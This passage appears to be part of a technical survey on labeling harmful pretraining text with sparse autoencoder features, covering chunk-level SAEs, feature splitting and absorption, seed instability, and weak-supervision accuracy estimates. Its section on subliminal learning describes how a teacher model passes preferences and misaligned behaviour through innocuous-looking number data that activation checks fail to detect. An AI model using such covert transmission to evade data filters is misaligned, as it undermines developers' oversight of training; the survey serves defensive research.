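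$$\text{SAE}_2(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathbf{x} - \text{SAE}_1(\mathbf{x})$$

The first SAE already captures grammar and other common patterns, so the second can learn what is specific to the subject. Fine-tuning the first SAE on the same text is simpler, but it may shift the existing features slightly without adding new ones.

Both remedies need a collection of text about the harm, so they help with dangers the developer already knows about. The developer could also use that collection to train a probe.

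### Harm that only a longer passage shows

An essay can lead its reader toward violence through a series of mild steps, and a set of instructions can be dangerous only as a whole. Activations on later tokens carry some information about earlier ones, so a feature could respond to such a passage. But an ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct each token's activations separately, which favors features that respond to particular words and formatting.

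*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses backtracking, or abandoning one plan for another while reasoning, to illustrate the problem. A feature that fires on the word "wait" may be mistaken for a backtracking detector, but it would also fire on a request to wait by an entrance, and it would miss a passage about a traveler who finds the route blocked and turns back.

Their alternative is to train SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. For a chunk of $L$ tokens, the SAE's input is the average activation

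$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbf{x}_t$$

One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighboring chunk in the same document, and the model processes the two chunks separately. Neighboring chunks usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so Cross-Chunk favors features for the subject.

Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs and two token-level ones on the same billion tokens, with Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the underlying model. In a random sample of 1,000 features from each, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features had a consistent meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level SAE. After they rewrote backtracking passages to remove the words that signal backtracking, a Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages, while features from the token-level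 SAEs detected under 5%. On the original passages, however, one of the token-level SAEs did best.

Cross-Chunk was better than the token-level SAEs at connecting related passages. The task was to take one chunk and find another from the same document that shared hardly any words with it. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level SAE.

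None of these tests involved harmful text. Also, 512 tokens is only about a page, so an argument that runs through a whole book could still go undetected. Averaging weakens the signal from a single dangerous sentence in a long chunk. A token-level feature might catch that sentence, so a developer would probably want both kinds of SAE.

### Text that shows no sign of what it teaches

A reader could at least find the mistakes in the flawed math solutions that persona vectors missed. In subliminal learning, which Weckbecker and colleagues also study, the data appears unrelated to the trait it passes on.

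Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

1. A prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
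4. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without ever seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's animal, even though it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behavior through a teacher's solutions to math problems. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) passed on animal preferences through eight more kinds of data, including lists of names and summaries of news stories, after using word rules and GPT-4.1 to remove any reference to the animal. The strength of the effect varied a lot. With news summaries, a preference for whales came through almost every time, while a preference for giraffes did not come through at all.

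### Why the teacher and student must share a base model

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, a condition that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also notes. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. The idea is easiest to see for a student trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the small difference between their weights, and let $J$ describe how the outputs on a training input respond to the weights. The outputs then differ by about $J\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and a training step with step size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \boldsymbol{\delta}$. The movement in the teacher's direction is

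$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \boldsymbol{\delta}\right) = \eta\, \|J\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the training input is about. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different $J$, and the result could have either sign. The argument covers teachers whose weights have changed slightly, so it doesn't directly explain transmission from a teacher that only has a special prompt.

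Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that the link between an animal and certain numbers is an accident of the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the link depended on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened it. But the student's preference shifted 1.9 times as much as it did without the noise in Gemma 2B, and 1.3 times as much in Llama 3.1 8B. A model with different weights wouldn't have the same link, so it would learn nothing about cats from the numbers.

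How the student stores the trait is less clear. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, earlier work found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Hadley and Gultepe found this only when they created the teacher by adding such a vector. When they prompted the teacher instead, a single vector trained on its data didn't reliably reproduce the preference.

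Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on a prompt seen in training. In one setup, a student model gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

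A successor pretrained from new random weights should therefore be at much less risk than one that starts from the teacher's base model. The risk is greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on text generated by a closely related model.

### Do activations reveal subliminal data?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether SAE features can detect subliminal data. Hadley and Gultepe ran the closest test, using average activations, and found no sign of the trait.

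In one experiment, two sets of 512 number sequences were run through the original model. One set came from a teacher with an added vector for an animal, and the other came from the model without that vector. The difference between the average activations on the two sets did not correlate with the direction for the animal. It also didn't point to any animal-related words, and adding it to the model's activations had no consistent effect on which animals the model preferred.

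This comparison is close to an average projection difference, with an animal's direction in place of a persona vector, because the second set consists of the model's own answers. Persona vectors would therefore probably miss such data too. SAE features might in theory respond to a signal that averaging removes, but a feature can respond only to the activations for one token or passage, and the trait may appear only as a slight preference for some numbers across thousands of sequences.

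Gradients worked somewhat better. On data from teachers with an added vector, the average gradient of the training loss correlated with the animal's direction, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. It showed no correlation when the teacher had a prompt instead. Hadley and Gultepe also knew which directions to check, and they doubt they would have found the correlation otherwise.

Other methods suggest that the information can be found in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's prompt, even from datasets that hardly changed the student. Egan and colleagues cite another project that looks for subliminal signals in a dataset's average representation, so whether activations can be used to detect them remains an open question.

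Egan and colleagues' own method looks at what training does to the student. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on each of several datasets from the same teacher and compare the changes in the weights. If $\bar{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} \propto S^{-1}\,\bar{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}$$

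Skills such as summarizing matter more for some datasets than others, so dividing by the variation across datasets suppresses them. A trait that the teacher passes on through everything it writes varies little, so it remains. Removing this direction from the weights eliminated the animal preference without hurting performance on the tasks tested. Amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait to someone who didn't know what to look for.

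The method has been shown only for animal preferences in one seven-billion-parameter model, and it needs several training runs. It produces a correction to the student's weights instead of a label for each document. For data written by another model, a developer can more easily record which model wrote it, test that model for unwanted traits, and avoid training closely related models on its output.

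## What does feature splitting do to the labels?

Feature splitting lowers the recall of labels. When an SAE divides a concept among several narrow features, a developer who uses only one of them finds only part of the harmful text. Requiring two of these features to agree can lower recall further. But narrow features can pick out a behavior without also catching similar ones.

### From one general feature to several narrow ones

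In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of increasing size on a small one-layer model. As the dictionary grew from 512 features to over 131,000, single features split into groups of related features. For example, one feature for base64 text became three narrower ones.

The sparsity penalty encourages feature splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has separate features for fraud, phones and investments. A passage about a phone scam activates two of them, and so does a passage about an investment scam. A larger dictionary has room for one feature for phone fraud and another for investment fraud. Each passage then needs only one active feature, and the general fraud feature may disappear.

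A developer with labeled examples can find the parts of a simple split. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a public SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". They detect such cases by adding features to a probe one at a time and counting a split when the next feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

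### When a general feature stops firing

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature remains in the dictionary, but it no longer fires on some cases that a more specific feature covers.

Chanin and colleagues explain this with the example of the word "short". Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activations for "short" are $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1.

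| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ | $1-\delta$ |
| "Short" | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$ | $1$ |

The SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly for every value of $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

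But the two features' activations add up to $2-\delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest when $\delta = 1$ and the general feature does not activate on "short". This proof uses a penalty that ignores the length of the decoder directions. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ here, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so full absorption still minimizes it.

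When Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations, absorption appeared as soon as one concept could occur only with another. If the general concept's strength varied, its feature sometimes still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. A labeling function with a high threshold would miss these weak activations too.

They then tested real SAEs on first letters, because the correct label is known for every token. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a "starts with S" feature with an F1 of 0.81. This feature didn't fire on "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected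 the model's ability to name the first letter.

No SAE feature performed as well as the probe on this task. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where the general feature fires weakly or several specific features replace it.

The experiment didn't involve harmful text, but many harmful concepts have the same structure. For example, every mention of a particular explosive is also a mention of an explosive. If that explosive has its own feature, the general explosives feature may not activate on it. Reading the examples that activate the general feature most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap, because those examples would all mention explosives.

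### Too few active features

Labels can also be worse if the SAE has the wrong L0, the average number of features active on a token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes concepts that tend to occur together. They created artificial activations from five concepts, with an average of two active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for four of the concepts each included part of the fifth, which often occurred with them. When the fifth concept instead tended to be absent if the others were present, each of those four features included a negative part of it.

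Mixing lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 concepts and a correct L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. This is another reason not to choose an SAE by its reconstruction error.

A scam feature that includes part of the direction for banking could fire on ordinary letters from banks. One that includes a negative part of the direction for poetry might miss a scam written in verse.

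On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the best text classification from small groups of SAE features at an L0 of about 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But in the first-letter experiment, single features had the highest F1 at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and a lower L0 gave higher precision and lower recall. A developer should therefore compare SAEs on the concept to be labeled.

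### Combining the votes of split features

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 passages in a corpus teach fraud, and an SAE has split fraud across five features. Each feature fires on 20% of the harmful passages and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The best rule for combining the features depends on how much they overlap. In a perfect split, every harmful passage activates exactly one feature. If the features fire independently, some harmful passages activate several features and $0.8^5$, or about 33%, activate none.

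| Rule | Harmful passages found, perfect split | Harmful passages found, independent features | Harmless passages flagged, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen feature | 200 | 200 | 99 |
| Any of the five | 1,000 | 672 | 494 |
| At least two of the five | 0 | 263 | 1 |

Flagging a passage when any of the split features fires finds the largest amount of harmful text, but it also flags about five times as many harmless passages as using a single feature. Requiring at least two features to fire removes almost all of these false positives, but it finds nothing if the split is so clean that no two features fire on the same passage.

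The figures in the last column are too favorable, because features for related concepts often fire on the same harmless text. If all five features fired on the same 99 harmless passages, such as banks' warnings about fraud, every rule would flag all 99. Requiring two features to fire instead of one would then lower recall without reducing false positives. Shared errors like these also distort statistical estimates of the features' accuracy.

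Real features will usually fall between a perfect split and independence. They overlap more when the developer counts votes over a whole passage, because different words in it can activate different features.

### Why the medical filter required two features

Rathi and Radford required two votes per token because of feature splitting and the uneven quality of descriptions. Their medical features ranged from one described as "references to health and medical information" to one for research data on a single drug, Galafold. Requiring a second vote guards against broad features that fire outside medicine and narrow features with wrong descriptions.

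With feature splitting, a medical token may activate only one narrow feature. If the Galafold feature has absorbed the general medical features, the name "Galafold" gets only one vote, which isn't enough for a medical label. In a clinical report, the rule that spreads labels to neighboring tokens would often correct this. But in a list of drug names that each activate only their own feature, no token would get the two votes needed to start the spreading.

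Rathi and Radford don't say how many tokens they lost this way. There are hundreds of medical features, so most medical tokens may well activate several. A developer could also accept a single vote from any feature that has proved precise on labeled examples, and require two votes from the rest.

### When narrow features help

Splitting helped when Bhalla and colleagues tried to change a model's formatting. DPO on Dolci made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. The team tried to reduce one style at a time and searched the model's answers for all five. They counted a style as fully corrected when it was as rare as it had been before DPO.

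Using a linear probe to filter out tokens with one style also made the other styles less common. The probe had apparently learned to detect heavy formatting in general. Filtering with SAE features affected the other styles less, but also removed less of the target style.

Bhalla and colleagues think splitting explains both results. If an SAE has separate features for bold type in Markdown and in LaTeX, neither needs to fire on emoji, but a filter that uses only one will miss the other kind of bold. This fits the results, though probes and SAE features differ in other ways that could also contribute to them.

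A developer who wants to remove one habit from a model may accept lower recall in return for this selectivity. But when the goal is to remove knowledge of weapons, missing harmful text is usually worse than losing some harmless text about chemistry.

### Grouping features that fire together

The most direct remedy is to find the split features and use them together, as Bhalla and colleagues do with their clusters. They compare features over whole prompts or answers. A search for features that fire on the same tokens would miss many that belong together. For example, the features for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" don't fire on the same token, and a general feature doesn't fire on the tokens where a specific one has fully absorbed it.

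Comparing whole texts can also group features that don't belong together. Bank accounts come up in many texts about fraud, so a fraud group might include features for ordinary banking. A developer needs to test the group on harmless texts about the same subject.

Bhalla and colleagues score a group of features by its average, which works for comparing two answers. The maximum is better for finding harmful text, because if a passage activates only one of ten narrow fraud features, the average is a tenth of what it would be if all ten fired.

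### Training SAEs that split concepts less

Matryoshka SAEs use a training method that reduces feature splitting and absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes an SAE that contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary includes the smaller ones and must reconstruct the activations by itself. This favors general features in the smallest dictionary and specific ones in the larger dictionaries.

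The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. On the word "short", it reconstructs only $(1-\delta)\mathbf{f}_1$, which leaves a squared error of

$$\|\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 - (1-\delta)\mathbf{f}_1\|^2 = 1 + \delta^2$$

With the sparsity penalty included, the loss on this word is $1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(2-\delta)$. If $\lambda$ is below 2, this is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, so absorption almost disappears when $\lambda$ is small. Without the smaller dictionary's error term, the loss is lowest at $\delta = 1$.

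Bussmann and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that a standard SAE absorbs the general feature and a Matryoshka SAE avoids this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than other designs, with competitive reconstruction, though they take more compute to train. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that Matryoshka SAEs do best at a moderate L0.

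Other methods keep a single dictionary. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for using features inconsistently across examples, while *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of words that occur together in the training text. Both reduced absorption. A developer would still need to measure recall on harmful text, because better scores on general SAE tests don't guarantee that it improves.

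### Does another training run find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

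Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in another SAE fired on fragments of longer words. A label that depends on such a feature could disappear if the pipeline is repeated with a different seed. The public Gemma Scope SAEs, which Rathi and Radford used, all started from the same seed, so comparing them wouldn't reveal this problem.

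In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-k SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, mostly on word fragments, punctuation and other surface patterns. But as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. The SAEs seem to divide the same information in different ways, so labels based on a group of related features should be more reproducible than labels based on a single feature.

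Two SAEs can work equally well with different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with that reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. But the best single feature for a known concept classified it about equally well in all of them. A developer can therefore switch to another SAE, but has to choose the features again with labeled examples instead of reusing the old list of feature numbers.

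Some SAE designs find the same features more consistently across training runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 81% of features in an SAE with the older sparsity penalty reappeared in nearly every run, but that SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a Top-k SAE of similar sparsity. The researchers also pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, and briefly trained a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations nearly as well, but this method could discard a rare harmful concept that only a few runs had found.

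Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, made SAEs more stable by requiring the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This also nearly eliminated features that never fire, in tests on two small models. It doesn't rule out absorption, because the features for "starts with S" and "short" meet the requirement for every value of $\delta$:

$$(\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2)\cdot\mathbf{f}_1 = 1, \qquad \mathbf{f}_2\cdot(\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = 1$$

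A developer who cares most about recall can label the same sample with several SAEs trained from different seeds and read the passages that only one of them flags. Agreement between the SAEs is weaker evidence that a label is correct, because they all use activations from the same model.

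## How can accuracy be estimated without ground truth?

A developer can estimate the accuracy of labeling functions from how often they agree, if their errors are independent. When two functions make unrelated mistakes, they agree more often than chance only because both tend to be right. With three such functions, the developer can work out the accuracy of each from how often each pair agrees. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on SAE features, so using it to label training data is still a proposal.

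### From patient records to labeling functions

The idea comes from medicine, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene estimated each observer's error rate anyway. The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", although it can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

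*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to labeling functions, which are rules that people write to label training data. In its simplest model, each labeling function has one probability of voting on an example and another of being right when it votes. The method estimates these probabilities by finding the values that make the observed votes most likely, assuming half of the examples belong to each class. If the model fits the data, the estimates improve with more unlabeled examples about as fast as ordinary training improves with more labeled ones.

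A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a complete system that combines the votes into labels and trains a classifier on them. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaced the step-by-step search with a formula that takes three functions at a time. On standard benchmark tasks, this triplet method was on average 170 times faster than the search.

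### The triplet method

The method is easiest to follow for functions that always vote, with +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Let $Y$ be the true label, also +1 or −1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the vote of function $i$. The product $\lambda_i Y$ is 1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y] = 2 \times \text{accuracy}_i - 1$$

A function that is always right has $a_i = 1$, and one that guesses has $a_i = 0$. The developer doesn't know $Y$ and so can't compute this average, but can compute the average product of two votes. Because $Y^2 = 1$,

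$$E_{12} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1 \lambda_2] = \mathbb{E}[(\lambda_1 Y)(\lambda_2 Y)] = a_1 a_2$$

The last step requires independent errors. A third function adds the equations $E_{13} = a_1 a_3$ and $E_{23} = a_2 a_3$. Multiplying $E_{12}$ by $E_{13}$ and dividing by $E_{23}$ leaves $a_1^2$, so

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

Suppose three functions have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which makes their $a$ values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The developer sees only that the first two agree on 74% of passages, the first and third on 66%, and the last two on 62%. The average products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives

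$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

which is an accuracy of 90%, as it should be.

The derivation also assumes that each function is equally accurate on harmful and harmless text. If all three were worse on harmful text, their mistakes would tend to fall on the same passages, and the average product would no longer equal $a_1 a_2$. We also can't tell from the agreements alone whether the functions are good or bad, because functions with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as the three in the example. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the functions are better than chance on average.

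Weak functions make the estimate unreliable because the formula divides by $E_{23}$. If the second and third functions are each right 55% of the time, $E_{23}$ is only 0.01, which is about the size of its sampling error with 10,000 passages. When there are more than three functions, Fu and colleagues compute each accuracy from every triplet and take the mean or median. Using randomly chosen triplets instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

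Functions that often abstain cause a similar problem, because two functions can be compared only on examples where both vote. In *Train and You'll Miss It*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on the estimation error that halves when this overlap quadruples.

### Features that fire or stay silent

SAE features need a different version of the method. A feature used as a labeling function either votes "harmful" or abstains, so any two features that vote on the same example agree, and the triplet formula would give every feature an accuracy of 100%.

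Counting silence as a vote for "harmless" doesn't solve this, because a useless feature can still get almost the same estimated accuracy as a useful one. Suppose 1% of passages are harmful. Two features fire on 60% of the harmful passages and 1% of the harmless ones, while a third is unrelated to harm and fires on 1% of both. The triplet formula estimates an accuracy of 98.8% for the two useful features and 98.6% for the useless one. The estimates are close because all three features are silent on nearly every passage, and the formula counts their shared silence as agreement.

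The remedy is to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. Let $p$ be the prevalence, or the share of passages that are harmful. Let $\alpha_i$ be the rate at which feature $i$ fires on harmful passages, which is its recall, and $\beta_i$ the rate at which it fires on harmless ones. Over the whole corpus, the feature fires at the rate

$$\mu_i = p\,\alpha_i + (1-p)\,\beta_i$$

If two features fire independently within each class, they fire together at the rate $p\,\alpha_1\alpha_2 + (1-p)\,\beta_1\beta_2$. Subtracting $\mu_1\mu_2$, the rate expected for two unrelated features, gives their covariance:

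$$C_{12} = p(1-p)(\alpha_1-\beta_1)(\alpha_2-\beta_2)$$

A useless feature has $\alpha = \beta$, so its covariance with every other feature is zero. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses an equivalent formula for classifiers whose accuracy differs between the two classes.

Each covariance is again a product of one term per feature, so the triplet formula still works:

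$$v_1 = \sqrt{\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\alpha_1-\beta_1)$$

But the result mixes the quality of the feature with the prevalence of harmful text. A developer who knows $p$ can separate them:

$$\alpha_i = \mu_i + v_i\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \beta_i = \mu_i - v_i\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Without $p$, the covariances fit many different answers. The table shows two of them for three invented features.

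| Feature | Fires on all passages | On harmful, if $p$ = 10% | On harmless, if $p$ = 10% | On harmful, if $p$ = 20% | On harmless, if $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 85% | 5% | 61% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 45% | 5% | 33% | 3% |
| C | 11% | 65% | 5% | 47% | 2% |

Both answers imply the same covariances. For example, the covariance of A and B is 0.0288 whether calculated as $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4$ or $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.3$. Yet feature A has a precision of 65% in one answer and 94% in the other.

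### Finding the prevalence from three features

The two answers differ in how often all three features fire on the same passage. In a set of 100,000 passages, all three should fire together on about 2,500 if 10% of the set is harmful and on about 1,890 if 20% is.

Three features are enough because they provide as many independent measurements as there are unknowns. Each feature either fires or doesn't, so there are eight possible combinations. Their frequencies must add up to 1, which leaves seven independent measurements. The seven unknowns are $p$, three values of $\alpha$ and three of $\beta$. Two features would provide only three measurements for five unknowns. Four would provide 15 measurements for nine unknowns, and the developer could use the extra six to check whether the model fits.

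Jaffe and colleagues solve for the prevalence directly. Let $F_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the average of $(F_1-\mu_1)(F_2-\mu_2)(F_3-\mu_3)$. Then

$$s = \frac{T}{v_1 v_2 v_3} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}\right)$$

For the invented features, $s$ is 2.67 if 10% of passages are harmful and 1.5 if 20% are. The calculation requires three features that each carry some information about harm. We must also assume that they fire more often on harmful text, because swapping the two classes would produce the same frequencies.

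The estimate is unreliable when harmful passages are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 passages are harmful, and three features each fire on 60% of them and on 1% of the harmless passages. All three fire together on about 22 passages, but chance could easily make the count 17 or 27. Jaffe and colleagues warn that their formulas become numerically unstable when nearly all examples belong to one class. In their tests on artificial data, the rarer class always made up at least 20% of the examples.

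Many label models therefore take the prevalence as given. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the prevalence is known, three independent functions are enough to recover a separate accuracy for each class by solving a quadratic equation. The developer could estimate the prevalence by labeling a random sample by hand. But if 1% of passages are harmful, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about 50 harmful ones, and the estimate would typically be off by about 14% of the true value.

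### Turning votes into a probability

Once the developer has estimates of $p$, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, every passage gets a probability of being harmful. The log-odds are a sum of one term for the prevalence and one for each feature:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_{i\ \text{fires}} \log\frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i} + \sum_{i\ \text{silent}} \log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{1-\beta_i}$$

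*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes this kind of sum as weighted majority voting. A feature gets a large weight if it fires much more often on harmful text than on harmless text.

Suppose 10% of the corpus is harmful and only feature A fires on a passage. The odds that the passage is harmful start at 1 to 9. Feature A firing multiplies them by 85/5, or 17, and B and C not firing multiplies them by 0.58 and 0.37. The final odds are 0.40, a probability of 29%. If 20% of the corpus is harmful, the same firing rates and covariances imply different accuracies for the features, and the probability for this passage becomes 85%. A wrong prevalence can therefore make a doubtful passage look clearly harmful.

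When a feature has low recall, its failure to fire on a passage is only weak evidence that the passage is harmless. If a feature fires on 5% of harmful passages and 0.1% of harmless ones, then when it doesn't fire, the odds that the passage is harmful are multiplied by about 0.95.

The developer can train the final classifier on these probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no. In Snorkel, the loss for a passage with a 29% probability of being harmful would be 29% of the loss for the label "harmful" plus 71% of the loss for "harmless". Doubtful labels then have less influence than clear ones.

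The classifier can also learn to recognize cases where every function abstains. Ratner, Bach and colleagues wrote 33 functions to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. All 33 abstained on one sentence about muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium, but a neural network trained on the combined labels classified it correctly. This probably works better for unfamiliar wording than for a harmful subject that every function misses.

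### When weighting beats a majority vote

Weighting helps most when the functions differ a lot in accuracy. Shin and colleagues point out that in a majority vote, many bad functions can outvote one good one. For example, if one function is right 95% of the time and eight others label at random, the majority is right only 62% of the time. A label model that estimates the accuracies correctly would use only the good function's labels.

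How much the weights help also depends on the number of votes per example. Ratner and colleagues explain in *Snorkel* that with few votes, the labeling functions rarely disagree, so weighting them changes little. With very many votes, the majority is nearly always right without weights. They expected the largest gains in between, and measured how many percentage points of label accuracy the weights added in five applications.

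| Application | Votes per example | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Married couples in the news | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Health records | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Chemical reactions | 1.2 | 0.1 |

This analysis applies to functions that can vote either way. When features can vote only "harmful", weights can matter even for a passage with a single vote. If 10% of the corpus is harmful, a passage on which only feature A fires has a 29% chance of being harmful, compared with 6% if only feature B fires. A developer who wants high recall could use weights to flag the first passage and keep the second, but a rule that counts votes treats them the same.

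Fu and colleagues compared classifiers trained on triplet labels with classifiers trained on majority votes. The table gives their F1 scores as percentages.

| Task | Share of positive examples | Majority vote | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with one politician on TV | 3% | 58.0 | 91.9 |
| Married couples in the news | 7% | 19.3 | 49.6 |
| Basketball videos | 12% | 8.1 | 37.9 |
| TV commercials | 32% | 91.8 | 92.3 |
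| Tennis rallies | 34% | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Spam comments | 49% | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Opinions about the weather | 53% | 87.3 | 88.9 |

The gains were large only on the three tasks with few positive examples. A majority vote doesn't account for how rare positives are, which may explain part of the difference. On the video tasks, the label model also used the fact that neighboring frames tend to have the same label. Fu and colleagues tuned their system on a small labeled set, so even these results depended partly on labeled data.

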